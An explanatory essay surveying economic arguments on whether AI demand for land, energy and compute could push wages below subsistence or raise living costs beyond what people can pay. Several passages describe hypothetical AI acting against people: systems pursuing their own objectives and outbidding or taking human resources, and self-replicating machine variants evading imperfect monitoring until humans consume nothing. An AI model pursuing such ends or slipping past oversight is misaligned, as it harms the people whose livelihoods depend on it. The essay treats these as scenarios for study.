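# Could AI demand for resources make human life unaffordable?

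## What it would mean for human life to become unaffordable

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on chips in data centres, which occupy land and use electricity, metals and building materials. People need many of the same resources for food, shelter and heat. The question is whether ordinary people could still buy what they need to stay alive if AI's demand for these resources became very large. It is most pressing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that, together with robots, can do every task a human worker can do. AGI would affect both what people spend and what they earn, because it would use the land and energy they use and supply the labour they sell.

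### Affordability and relative prices

Economic historians have a useful measure for this problem, because they compare the living standards of people who earned different money, ate different food and lived centuries apart. Allen (2013), in *Poverty Lines in History, Theory, and Current International Practice*, divides a labourer's annual earnings by the annual cost of keeping a family at a stated poverty line, and calls the result the welfare ratio. A labourer with a ratio of one earns just enough to keep the family at that line, and a labourer with a lower ratio earns too little. Affordability generalises this ratio to a person's income from any source divided by the cost of the subsistence bundle, which is the food, shelter, energy and other goods a person needs to survive. Life is unaffordable for a person when this ratio is below one, meaning that their income can't cover the cost of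 the bundle.

Affordability can fall below one in several ways, as some invented figures show.

| Case | Daily income | Daily cost of the bundle | Affordability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60 | $20 | 3 |
| Wages fall | $15 | $20 | 0.75 |
| Prices rise | $60 | $80 | 0.75 |
| Wages fall and prices rise | $30 | $40 | 0.75 |
| Income rises, prices rise faster | $600 | $800 | 0.75 |

In the last row, the person has ten times as many dollars as at the start but cannot live on them. A forecast of income alone, however high or low, is therefore not enough to determine whether people can afford to live.

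Whether a wage covers the cost of living depends heavily on which goods are counted. Allen prices a "respectability" basket, with bread, meat and beer, and finds that labourers in eighteenth-century London earned only a little more than it cost. He also prices a bare subsistence basket of the cheapest local grain (oats in north-western Europe, sorghum in Beijing), legumes, a little fat and hardly any meat. The London labourers earned about four times the cost of this basket, while labourers in central and eastern Europe and in Asia earned roughly its cost. When Allen raises the allowance to 2,100 calories per person per day, enough for a labourer to do the work that earns the wage, earnings in central and southern Europe and in Asia fall below subsistence around 1800. He infers that these men either had no families to support or had wives and children who also earned. If one wage does not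 cover the basket, other income may have made up the difference.

Recent data on food show that affordability depends on income as well as cost. The World Bank's *Can income keep up with the rising cost of a healthy diet?* (2026) reports estimates made jointly with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. A healthy diet, which is a higher standard than survival, cost an average of $4.28 per person per day in 2025, adjusted for price differences between countries. About 2.7 billion people could not afford it. In low-income economies, the average cost has fallen since 2023, but the number of people who could not afford the diet rose from 482 million in 2024 to 488 million in 2025. In some richer countries, food costs are above the median but most residents can afford them.

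Dollar prices can mislead in another way. Suppose that an hour of work pays $20, a day's food costs $10 and a shirt costs $20. Automation then lowers the price of the shirt to 10 cents and the food to $6, while the hourly wage falls to 50 cents. Both prices have fallen, but a day's food now takes twelve hours of work to buy instead of half an hour, while a shirt takes twelve minutes instead of an hour. The relative price of food, meaning its price measured in hours of work or in other goods rather than in money, has risen. A day's food used to be worth half a shirt and is now worth sixty. Historians have long used a similar measure, which Allen calls the "grain wage", the quantity of grain that a day's labour buys. For someone with only labour to sell, it is a better guide to survival than any general price index.

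### Opportunity cost and comparative advantage

The usual argument for optimism about human wages rests on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up when a resource is used for something. Econlib, an economics website, gives the example of a master handloom weaver in nineteenth-century Lancashire who is better than the apprentice at every task, including winding yarn onto bobbins. The apprentice still winds the bobbins, because any time the master spent winding would be time away from the loom. A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if they can make it at a lower opportunity cost than another producer, even if they are worse at it. David Ricardo formalised this idea in 1817.

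The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who criticizes the use of comparative advantage in debates about AI, gives a worked example of it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania is slower at both, needing 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns and they do not trade, Freedonia works 18 + 8 = 26 hours and Sylvania works 30 + 20 = 50.

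The opportunity costs differ, however. Freedonia could make 22.5 buns in the 6 hours it takes to make 10 hotdogs, so it gives up 2.25 buns per hotdog. Sylvania gives up only 1.5, which makes hotdogs its comparative advantage. Suppose Freedonia sends Sylvania 30 buns in exchange for 15 hotdogs. Freedonia then works 25 hours, making 60 buns (16 hours) and 15 hotdogs (9 hours), while Sylvania works 45 hours, making 45 hotdogs and no buns. Each country ends up with the same 30 hotdogs and 30 buns as before but works less. Trade saves time because Sylvania is 1.7 times slower at making hotdogs but 2.5 times slower at making buns. If it were slower at both by the same factor, specialising would save neither country any time.

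The theorem shows that both sides can gain from trade, whichever is more productive, but not how much each gains. In Yudkowsky's example, any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog makes both countries better off. At 2 buns, Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five. Near either end of the range, one country gains almost nothing.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the gain from trade is enough for anyone to live on. Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour "goes on existing", whether or not it earns enough to keep the labourer alive. To extend his example, suppose Sylvania's people need exactly 30 hotdogs and 30 buns to survive for a week, and have 46 hours of labour to give. Without trade, making that food takes 50 hours, so their affordability is 46/50, or 0.92. Trade with Freedonia cuts the labour needed to 45 hours, which raises their affordability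 to 46/45, or 1.02, and they survive. If they had only 44 hours to give, they would still gain from the trade, but they would starve.

Now suppose a third country starts selling 15 hotdogs for 20 buns. Sylvania cannot match that price without doing worse than it would alone, so it loses its customer. It can switch to making buns and buy its hotdogs from the newcomer. That takes 70 buns, or 46.7 hours of work, which is still less than the 50 hours it would need without trade. But Sylvania has only 46 hours, so its affordability falls to 0.99. Comparative advantage held at every step, but it only compares trade with no trade at a given moment. A country can gain from trade in that sense and still be worse off than it was the year before because of a new competitor.

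The comparison with no trade also assumes that each party has the right to refuse. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky, points out that the countries in Ricardo's theory own themselves and can refuse a bad bargain, which horses never could. A country with its own fields can refuse and go back to self-sufficiency, but a person who owns no land may then have nothing to eat, so a bargain can be better for them than no trade and still be very poor.

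### Fixed factors and rent

Land matters here because investment cannot make more of it. Economists call an input to production reproducible if investment can produce more of it, as with machines, and fixed if investment cannot. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, a preprint by Song (2026), applies this distinction to an automated economy, in which software, design and manufactured goods may become very cheap while land, good locations and energy connections stay in fixed or slowly growing supply. The owner of a fixed input earns income from its scarcity, and economists call this income rent.

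One buyer's demand can raise another buyer's cost of living through rent. If a farmer leases a field for $100 a year to grow wheat, and a new bidder would pay $1,000 for it, the opportunity cost of growing wheat there has risen tenfold, even though nothing about farming has changed. The farmer must match the bid or leave. If this happens to enough fields, the price of wheat has to rise until growing it is as profitable as the alternative. Ricardo's 1817 book also includes this side of the argument, concluding that land rent grows as population increases.

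How far extra demand raises a price depends on supply elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one per cent. With an elasticity of 2, a 10 per cent price rise increases the quantity supplied by 20 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.1, it increases the quantity by only 1 per cent, so a large increase in demand mostly raises the price. If the supply of a resource cannot increase at all, its elasticity is zero.

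The supply of most resources can grow given enough time, but some grow much more slowly than others. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett's essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, notes that doubling the American railway network would be an enormous project, whereas the world's supply of compute (the processing capacity AI systems run on) doubles every few years. Barnett therefore suggests that buildings and infrastructure might be the scarce factor soon after AGI arrives, and land and energy in the long run.

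Resources in fixed supply affect wages as well as prices. The economist Philip Trammell shows this with two simple production functions. Let *K* be the quantity of machines, *L* the quantity of human labour, and *A* and *B* the productivity of each. If machines are perfect substitutes for people and nothing else is scarce, output is *AK* + *BL*. One more worker then adds *B* to output however many machines there are, so adding machines doesn't change the wage. If some natural resource is fixed, doubling both people and machines yields less than double the output, which Trammell represents by taking the square root, √(*AK* + *BL*). The wage is now *B* / 2√(*AK* + *BL*), which shrinks as machines multiply. A hundredfold increase in the combined workforce of people and machines cuts it to a tenth. Trammell notes that natural resources take a fairly small share of total spending today, and judges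 that this effect looks weak for an economy not too far from present conditions, but his result doesn't establish how strong it would be in a much larger one.

### Work, wages and the means to live

People often conflate three questions about AI and human livelihoods: whether humans will have work, whether their wages will cover what they need to survive, and whether they will have enough to live on from any source.

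Comparative advantage gives reason to hope that people will still have work, at least where they remain free to trade. But as Epoch AI puts the objection, a job can always exist if somebody will accept a low enough wage, and few people would take comfort in a job that does not pay for food.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) argues that in a world with AGI, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the compute required to do the same work. If the compute that could replace an hour of a bookkeeper's time would earn $3 in its next best use, the bookkeeper's wage would converge to about $3 an hour. That wage would be higher if compute were scarce and had valuable uses elsewhere, and lower if compute were abundant. Ten hours of work at $3 an hour would earn $30, enough to buy one and a half of the $20 bundles in the table above, but less than half of an $80 bundle.

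Even the direction of wages is uncertain. Trammell finds that in nearly every economic model, full automation raises total output and shrinks labour's share of it, and total wages are the product of the two. If output is now 100 and workers receive 60 per cent of it, their wages total 60. If output then grows tenfold, their wages would total 100 if their share fell to 10 per cent, but 30 if it fell to 3 per cent.

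Wages are only one kind of income. People also receive investment returns, rent, and pensions or other state transfers. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years at about one in three, yet Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to leave most people far better off. They run a company that aims to automate labour, so they have a stake in the optimistic forecast, but the two forecasts are consistent. Someone who earns $5 a day and receives $30 in dividends and transfers can buy a $20 subsistence bundle 1.75 times over. If competition for land and energy raises the bundle's price to $70, however, that person's affordability falls to 0.5. Dividends and transfers therefore have to grow with the price of subsistence to keep people alive.

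Writers hold four views on how this would turn out. Some think trade, together with limits on how much AI can exist, would keep human life affordable. Others expect AI's demand for land and energy to raise the cost of staying alive beyond what ordinary people can pay. A third group doubts that powerful AIs would buy resources at all when they could take them. A fourth grants that wages may collapse but thinks people could live on income from assets and transfers, with legal limits on the resources AI may use.

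## The case that trade and limits on AI keep life affordable

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepts in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that AI may one day outperform humans at every task. He thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs even then.

Smith argues that however fast companies build chips, the world has a finite amount of compute at any moment, and its owners will use it for the most valuable work. People can earn money doing the remaining work, even if an AI could do it better, because human brains and muscles use no compute. The master weaver likewise leaves the bobbins to the apprentice because the master is short of time, and that shortage doesn't limit the apprentice. Smith calls a limit that applies to one producer but not another a producer-specific constraint, and a shortage of compute is one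 because it limits AI but not people.

### Who does the work

Smith illustrates the choice with invented figures. One gigaflop, a unit of computing, can run either an AI doctor for an hour's appointment worth $1,000 or an AI electrical engineer whose work is worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200, and anything else she could do in that hour is worth much less. Suppose her next-best work is worth $50, and there is one gigaflop and one human hour to allocate.

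| Arrangement | AI produces | Human produces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as doctor, human in other work | $1,000 | $50 | $1,050 |
| AI as engineer, human as doctor | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

The second arrangement produces more than twice as much, even though the AI is five times better at doctoring. Nobody has to plan it, because the owner of the gigaflop won't give up $2,000 of engineering to sell an appointment worth $1,000, so patients who want a doctor hire the human.

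Steve Newman, an AI blogger, replied in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that this leaves out some drawbacks of employing people. An AI might finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person. Jobs might also change faster than people can retrain. Smith shares the second worry, and imagines AI taking over medicine for a decade and the work then returning to people after medical schools have shrunk.

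Newman also points out that most jobs use valuable inputs besides labour, and that an AI may make better use of them. This objection is more serious because it applies even to a worker who needs no retraining. Suppose the human doctor charges $200 for an hour's appointment and rents a consulting room for $50 an hour, which leaves her up to $150. If an AI company would pay $250 an hour for the room, her fee would no longer cover the rent, so she couldn't work there even for no pay. She would still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but she would have to practise somewhere cheaper or own the room.

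### What sets the wage

Even without the rent, the example gives only a range for the doctor's fee, from the $50 she could make elsewhere to the $200 the appointment is worth to a patient. Her fee will be near the top if patients outnumber doctors and near the bottom if doctors outnumber patients.

Smith expects high pay because AI would make society rich. If output per person reached $10 million in 2024 dollars, he argues, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. But whether a barber could live on $300 haircuts would depend on the price of food and rent.

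In Restrepo's model, the wage converges to the opportunity cost of the compute that could do the same work. In Smith's example, the AI doctor is worth five times as much as the human, so a fifth of a gigaflop would replace an hour of her work. At $2,000 a gigaflop, that compute would cost $400, which is more than her appointment is worth, so nobody automates it. If the price fell to $500 a gigaflop, the compute would cost $100, and she could charge no more than that.

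In the simplest version of Restrepo's model, machines can do every kind of work and nothing is scarce except compute and human skill. Let *Q* be the quantity of compute, *H* the number of workers, *α* the compute needed to replace one worker, and *A* the output that one more unit of compute produces. Total output is *A*(*Q* + *αH*), and each worker earns *Aα*. As in Trammell's example without a scarce natural resource, adding machines doesn't change the wage. If replacing a worker takes 3 units of compute and each unit produces $10, the wage stays at $30 while output grows without limit, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. To illustrate how far it could fall, Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, cites estimates that a human brain performs at most 10^18 operations per second, or 10^28 for ten billion brains, and that the world's computers might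 eventually perform 10^54.

Smith rejects the common objection that compute will become too cheap for people to compete with. Smith argues that however abundant AI becomes, more of it creates more wealth, which increases demand for AI and raises the opportunity cost of using it for low-value work. Restrepo's model supports part of this argument. Suppose better software halves the compute needed for every kind of work. Replacing the worker now takes 1.5 units of compute instead of 3, but each unit produces $20 instead of $10, so the wage is still $30. The wage would fall, to about $15, only if the software improved at this worker's job and no other.

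But Smith also says that AI's opportunity cost rises without limit, and in Restrepo's model it doesn't. If owners put all their compute into engineering, engineering would become plentiful and medical care scarce, until an extra appointment was worth more than an extra hour of engineering. Owners would then move compute into medicine. Restrepo calls work like this a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing unless the work expands too. His other examples include producing energy and feeding people. In his model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it as well. He notes that this is consistent with trade theory, in which a very large country can make both goods and set their relative price. Other work, such as hospitality or crafts, may stay with people because it isn't worth the compute. But pay for that work can't rise far, because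 if haircuts became expensive enough, they would be worth automating.

The transition to this outcome could be smooth or abrupt. If compute limits the pace of automation, as Smith assumes, Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout the transition, although some occupations do worse for a time. If software limits the pace and compute is plentiful, each breakthrough can suddenly cut an occupation's pay. Smith also cites a model by economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages drop suddenly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last human task.

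Smith's answer on abundance also assumes that people never run out of profitable uses for AI. The economist Luis Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, works out what happens if they do. He treats work as a stock of problems, each worth 1 when solved, and supposes that AI solves a fraction *z* of those it attempts. While there are more problems than compute can handle, a unit of compute is worth *z*, and people earn money by saving compute. If compute outgrows the stock of problems, some compute sits idle and the price of compute falls to zero. If AI can work without human help, it then replaces everyone less capable, and most of the income goes to whoever owns the scarce problems. If every job still requires a person, for legal or practical reasons, all the income goes to labour. Garicano's example is radiology, where AI models beat radiologists on some benchmarks in 2017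 but demand and pay for radiologists were at record highs in 2025.

Businesses can also create new problems for AI to solve, at a cost *C* for specifying the job, supplying the data and checking the result. If *z* is 0.8 and *C* is 0.3, they keep creating problems until compute is scarce again and earns 0.5. If *C* is 0.9, they stop, and compute earns nothing. Smith's claim that a richer society will always find more for AI to do amounts to assuming that *C* stays below *z*. That looks reasonable for a society with as many unmet needs as today's. But Garicano holds *C* constant, and it would rise if new projects needed land or energy that AI was making more expensive.

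In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025), Maxwell Tabarrok uses history to argue for confidence about wages. By his account, workers have received 50 to 60 per cent of output for at least two centuries, even though machines took over almost all the work people did in 1800. When farming mechanised, people spent less of their income on food and more on things like textiles and cars, which other workers made. Tabarrok adds that over the past three centuries, population growth, cities, transport and communications put the average worker in competition with tens or hundreds of millions more people. Many of them were better at every job, yet the incomes of low-skilled workers rose a great deal.

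This history is good evidence that automation and more capable competitors need not lower wages. However, each of those competitors could do only one job at a time, and nobody could make a thousand copies of a good engineer. In Smith's terms, they faced a tight producer-specific constraint, and it is unclear whether AI will face one too. In a follow-up, *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) reports that his critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Matthew Barnett basically accept that human labour would not become worthless, but disagree with him about how much it would be worth.

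People might also earn a living from work that customers want a human to do. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* that such services would stay scarce after automation because humans are scarce. Someone who wants to hear a human pianist will not accept a robot, however well it plays. Phil Trammell shows in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that even a mild preference of this kind could in theory keep labour's share of income high, because people value each extra machine-made good less as such goods become plentiful. He doubts it will in practice, partly because many other things will also stay scarce. He also notes that in the simplest models, wages rise once machines can do everything.

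### Smith's condition about energy

Econlib, which restated the optimistic case in 2026, concedes that cheap enough compute lowers the minimum to which wages can fall. It cites a 280-fold fall between 2022 and 2024 in the cost of running a system as capable as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. A worker whose pay fell 280-fold would be no worse off if everything she bought became 280 times cheaper. Software might become that much cheaper, but food and housing might not, because they need land and energy, which AI also needs.

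Smith's 2024 argument depends on a limit that applies only to AI. "Compute is a constraint that's specific to AI," he writes. "Energy is not." If more energy is all it takes to make more compute, AI owners could bid the price of energy so high that people can't afford fuel, electricity or even food. He compares this to what happened to horses after motor vehicles arrived.

A shortage of chips can keep life affordable by limiting what AI owners will pay for other resources. Suppose a person needs $20 of energy, food and housing a day to stay alive, and earns $30 a day. If AI owners could use the same resources to produce $50 of machine work, they would pay up to $50 for them. At that price, the person's affordability (wage divided by the cost of staying alive) is 30/50, or 0.6. If there are no spare chips, AI owners have no use for extra energy and don't bid for it. The resources still cost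 $20, so affordability is 1.5. The person's skills and wage are the same in both cases.

Smith gave two reasons for thinking that people would not starve. First, most governments would probably limit AI's use of energy, or tax its owners, before they let that happen. Second, energy may not be what limits AI. The cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, according to Rock's Law, but energy prices have not changed much, so Smith infers that bottlenecks other than energy make compute expensive.

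Newman pressed Smith on both points. On the first, he observed that Smith was now relying on politics instead of economics. He took up the second in a March 2024 email exchange, which he published in *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman asked why a "planetary overlord" who cares only about material wealth would feed and house people instead of putting everything into chip factories. A farm robot could clear land for a factory, farmland could hold solar panels, and building materials could go into robots instead of houses. Newman accepted that compute is limited in the short term, because nobody can turn energy into chips overnight, but argued that the ruler would invest in removing that limit in the long term. He also didn't see why Rock's Law would stop this, since the world could go on building factories of the current or previous generation even if each new generation cost more. Smith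 replied, "Yep." That leaves Rock's Law as a reason to expect compute to grow more slowly, but not to stop growing.

Smith said he didn't know whether investment would eventually remove the limit, and that it depended on technology. He argued that people could impose a limit themselves by restricting the energy that goes to data centres. Another option was to nationalise natural resources and share out the proceeds. By the end, Smith and Newman agreed on most of the argument. If there is a limit on how much AI the world can run, whether natural or imposed, comparative advantage should leave plenty of work for people. Sharing out wealth would make work less necessary. Without a limit or shared wealth, a potentially large part of the population would fall into poverty, although Smith added that this could happen only if AI replaced every human skill. Newman did not expect any serious natural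 limit in practice, and if he is right, the optimistic case depends on governments imposing a limit or sharing out wealth.

Smith's emphasis has since moved in that direction. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he added a preface saying that most readers had wrongly thought he was guaranteeing good jobs for everyone. He had claimed only that such jobs were possible if some limit applied to AI and not to humans. The real economic danger, he wrote, is that AI will take so much land and energy that too little is left for people. Smith now presents the post as an argument for some legal limit on data centres, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

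In another 2026 post, *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, he writes that a decent life requires a minimum share of natural resources, and that the danger is people becoming "too expensive to sustain". He therefore favours long-run limits on the resources AI uses, but opposes banning data centres now because he considers their construction the main source of American growth.

### Whether trade itself could keep resources cheap

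None of these writers makes the stronger claim that trade between people and AI keeps land, energy and food affordable without any legal limit, and Smith's warning about energy contradicts it. Restrepo comes closest, with a proof that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI.

The proof uses a hypothetical "no-AGI zone", where a group of workers produces as people did before AGI. If 100 workers could make $6,000 of goods a day there, employers outside would have to pay them at least that much in total, or the workers would be better off in the zone. Some individuals may still earn less than before, since the result covers only total wages. The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the model need no land or energy to live or work, so they don't compete with AI for either. To cover machines that do physical work, Restrepo reinterprets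 compute as a bundle of energy and computing, but only the machines use it.

He acknowledges that the argument fails if other resources are scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. If the 100 workers rent their land for $500 a day and an AI company offers $7,000, the workers can't match the offer with the $6,000 of goods they produce, and the zone closes. Restrepo expects the harm to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, wages and the returns to land and other scarce factors would rise in total, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This is true of people as a group, but not necessarily of each person. If the workers own the zone's land, they can lease it for $7,000 a day and stop working, but if they are tenants, the landlord gets that money.

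The stronger claim can still be reconstructed from these arguments by adding some premises. One is that the limit on AI holds down its use of energy and land. Smith's observation that compute is always finite doesn't establish this, because a finite amount of compute can still use more electricity than a country can spare. Suppose a country generates 100 units of electricity, of which people need 60 and AI uses 10. If chip production limits AI to 30 units, total demand is 90, and the price can stay close to the cost of generation. If it limits AI to 50 units, total demand is 110, and the price rises until somebody goes without.

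The argument also depends on supply keeping up with demand. If generation had meanwhile grown to 150 units, even the fivefold increase would leave enough for everyone. AI might help by designing cheaper power stations, but it would have to add to supply faster than it added to demand, which is harder for land than for electricity. People also need a way to pay, either wages that hold up because compute stays valuable or a share in the resources that become expensive.

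Given these premises, trade itself could help keep life affordable, because people who buy from AI may need fewer resources than people who provide for themselves. Suppose that growing a person's food takes one acre by human methods and a quarter of an acre on a farm run by AI. Rent per acre could then rise fourfold before the land needed to feed that person cost more than it used to. If rent rose tenfold, that land would cost two and a half times as much as before, even with the more efficient farm.

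## The case that AI demand for land and energy prices people out

In 1798, Thomas Malthus argued that population growth keeps most people at the edge of survival because more and more of them have to live off the same land. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), the economists Korinek and Stiglitz ask whether advanced AI could bring those conditions back, with machines as the growing population.

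### Malthus's mechanism

When more workers farm the same land, each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. Employers pay a worker no more than that worker adds, so wages fall as the population grows. The population keeps growing until wages fall to what a family needs to survive. If wages fall further, hunger and smaller families reduce the population. Wages therefore settle at subsistence, and better technology raises them only until the population catches up.

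Suppose that *L* workers in a valley harvest 100√*L* bushels of grain a year, and that each needs 5 bushels to survive. One more worker adds about 50/√*L* bushels, which is also the wage. With 25 workers, the wage is 10 bushels and the population grows. It stops growing at 100 workers, when the wage is down to 5. The harvest is then 1,000 bushels, of which the workers receive 500 and the landowners 500. If a better plough doubles the harvest, the wage rises to 10 bushels, then falls back to 5 as the population grows to 400. The workers are then as poor as before, while the landowners' rent has risen from 500 bushels to 2,000.

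*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) says that in such an economy "the marginal human was dispensable". Advanced countries escaped this with the Industrial Revolution, and their output has grown about 20-fold since. Technology improved faster than the population grew, so labour replaced land as the scarce input and wages rose. People also chose to have fewer children than they could afford.

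AI may well speed up technological progress, which would help wages. But people's decisions to have smaller families don't slow the growth of a machine workforce, which can expand as fast as companies can build chips and robots.

### Who gains when machines multiply

Korinek and Stiglitz model AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. Output is *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*), where *K* is capital, *H* is human labour and *M* is machine labour. Adding a machine raises output by the value of the machine's work. It also makes labour slightly less scarce and capital slightly scarcer, so wages fall and the return to capital rises. They prove that capital owners gain exactly what the existing workforce loses.

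The loss may be temporary. High returns encourage investment, and if capital eventually grows in step with the enlarged workforce, wages return to their earlier level. Workers then receive a shrinking share of a growing economy without becoming poorer, much as in Restrepo's model. But if production also needs something that investment can't increase, such as land, real wages fall. Even if machines and capital both grow a hundredfold, they have to share the same land, so each addition produces less, and landowners "absorb all the rents".

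More expensive land can hurt workers even if production doesn't need land and wages hold steady. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and spends $30 of it on housing. If demand from richer people raises the rent to $90, the worker has $10 left for everything else instead of $70, even though other prices haven't changed. Korinek and Stiglitz imagine a city with its jobs at the centre, where people who live on rents take the most central homes and workers move to the outskirts and commute longer. They add that a tax on land rents could compensate workers without discouraging production.

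These results describe where the economy ends up, and they would hold even if land became a serious constraint only after centuries of growth.

### A Malthusian race

The last part of the same paper, which Korinek and Stiglitz call more speculative, considers AI that is much more intelligent than people. This might come about in two ways. Rich people might buy technology that enhances their minds, and pull so far ahead of everyone else that they amount to a separate species. Or AI systems might develop apart from people, with their own objectives, and people might be unwilling or unable to own them. In either case, ordinary people would compete for resources with beings far more productive than they are.

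Korinek and Stiglitz compare people and AI systems on how well they produce goods and how well they turn goods into more of themselves. People turn food and housing into new people by a biological process that has barely changed. AI systems turn energy, silicon and aluminium into more AI, at a cost that has fallen fast. According to Moore's law, computing power per dollar doubles about every two years. Since AI is also getting better at production, people fall behind on both measures and lose out in the long run unless somebody intervenes.

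Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, formally models the competition between people and machines for resources. Human labour, machine labour and a fixed factor such as land or energy produce the economy's output, which people and machines divide. Each population's growth depends on how much output it receives, and output used by one is unavailable to the other.

At first, people without the skills that an AI-dominated economy needed would lose income, but humanity as a whole would benefit. AI would make the economy more productive, and it would compete mostly for resources that matter little to human consumers, such as silicon. Programmers and owners of intellectual property would do especially well. As AI systems multiplied, they would start bidding for land and energy, and prices would rise faster than ordinary people's incomes. More and more couples might then decide that,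 given the cost of space and education, they couldn't afford to raise enough children to replace themselves. Korinek and Stiglitz think this would be enough to shrink the population, and they don't expect people to starve in the way Malthus described.

People would start out owning some of the scarce land and energy, and those who kept their share could go on using it however high the price rose. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that owners would sell, because AI systems could earn more from the same resources and would outbid any human buyer. So they suggest restricting such sales to create a kind of human "reservation". The suggestion assumes that very powerful AI systems would respect human property.

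The race also depends on AI consuming resources for its own ends. If people own the AI, its output belongs to them, and the land it occupies ultimately serves human customers. Those owners could still outbid people without property.

### Whether prices would contain self-copying AI

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) find in a model that market prices offer much less protection than one would expect against machines that multiply for their own sake. Prices might seem to prevent this, since no company wants to pay for machines that build more machines instead of goods it can sell.

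In their economy, firms use hardware and a fixed supply of electricity to make consumption goods and new hardware. Software on each machine directs it to first make a certain number of new machines, each carrying a copy of the same software, and then use any remaining capacity to make goods for people. In an efficient economy, each machine makes exactly one replacement. Occasionally, a copying error produces a variant that makes slightly more than one.

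If buyers understand the software perfectly, they can pay less for the variant. When its copies are worth nothing, firms have no reason to give it the electricity to make extra copies, so it doesn't spread. Prices can then keep the economy efficient. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the variant gets as much electricity as the others and makes more copies of itself than they do. The only stable outcome is then that machines make only machines and humans consume nothing.

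More realistically, buyers have an accurate but imperfect measure of how many copies a machine has made. Suppose the measurement can be off by up to 0.1 machines, with errors becoming steadily more common towards zero. A machine that makes 1.1 copies then produces a suspicious reading half the time. If buyers respond by destroying all of its copies, it leaves an average of 0.55, and its line dies out. But a machine that makes 1.01 copies produces a suspicious reading only 0.5 per cent of the time, so it leaves an average of about 1.005. After a thousand generations, its line would be about 140 times as large. A better measure would catch smaller deviations, but some would always be small enough to go undetected. Ely and Szentes prove that unless buyers understand the software perfectly, zero human consumption is again the only stable outcome.

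This is a reason to doubt that prices will keep AI producing what people want, but it isn't evidence that AI will make energy expensive. In the disastrous outcome, people own the electricity, but its price is zero and firms make nothing for them to buy. They go without because production has drifted away from their needs, not because machines have outbid them. In Ely and Szentes's model, people can unplug a machine but can't change its software, and no government steps in as consumption shrinks. A society that noticed the drift could do more than adjust the prices of machines.

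### Which goods would become dearer

Korinek returned to prices in 2024, partly to answer the idea, popular in Silicon Valley, that AGI will make everything cheap. He points out that if computers become cheaper relative to houses, houses must become more expensive relative to computers. Computers, robots and human labour could all become cheap relative to housing, energy and food. That would hurt anyone who lives on wages, because their wages would buy less of these necessities.

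He makes the same point in reply to Smith's argument from comparative advantage. People and machines will always be able to gain from trade, but the terms of trade (how much each side gets for what it sells) can worsen for people, as they did for Sylvania when a new competitor arrived.

Korinek judges which prices might rise by asking which inputs investment can increase. A leading Nvidia chip cost around $60,000 when he was writing, partly because few factories could make it, but he was certain that the same computing power would be much cheaper within a few years. Investment can't create more land on earth, although high land prices have encouraged ways of using less of it, such as skyscrapers, and might eventually lead machines to settle beyond the planet. He says energy and raw materials are also limited, but he expects people to keep finding better ways to obtain them, possibly including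 nuclear fusion.

His claim about housing, energy and food is informal. His equation for the age of AGI contains only capital, human labour and machines, so nothing in it is fixed and output can grow without limit. His point that land prices could rise comes from a separate discussion of what the equation leaves out.

An unreviewed preprint by Song, written with extensive help from AI, gives a formal reason to doubt that automation must raise rents. In Song's model, people divide a fixed stock of general resources between automated goods and direct consumption, and they spend more on land when they have more left for direct consumption. Automation therefore raises rents in the model only if people end up spending less in total on automated goods. Suppose they have 100 units, use 40 to obtain automated goods, and spend an amount equal to the remaining 60 on land. Automation then halves the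 cost of the goods. If people buy one and a half times as many, they use only 30 units, and rents rise to 70. If they buy three times as many, they use 60, and rents fall to 40.

However, Song assumes that making automated goods takes no land. If AI needs land and electricity, and people use far more AI when it is cheap, demand for both resources rises. Song's condition concerns how consumers spend the money they save through automation, whereas the pessimists worry mostly about the land and energy that the machines use.

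### Barnett's argument about wages

The most direct case that wages could fall below what people need to survive is Matthew Barnett's January 2025 essay for Epoch AI. He starts from a standard equation in which output is *A* *L*^*a* *K*^*b*, where *L* is labour, *K* is capital and *A* is the level of technology. AGI that can do any job would hugely increase *L*. If capital and technology stay the same, each extra worker adds less to output, so wages fall. This could happen soon after AGI arrives if companies can add AI workers much faster than they can build factories, roads and other infrastructure.

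Barnett calls this version of the argument potentially misleading, because AGI would also help to build infrastructure and invent technology. Doubling every input should double output, since a second, identical earth would produce as much as the first. In that case, labour and capital can grow together without reducing wages. But companies can't double the amount of land, and when land is fixed, as in Trammell's example, wages fall unless technology improves fast enough to compensate.

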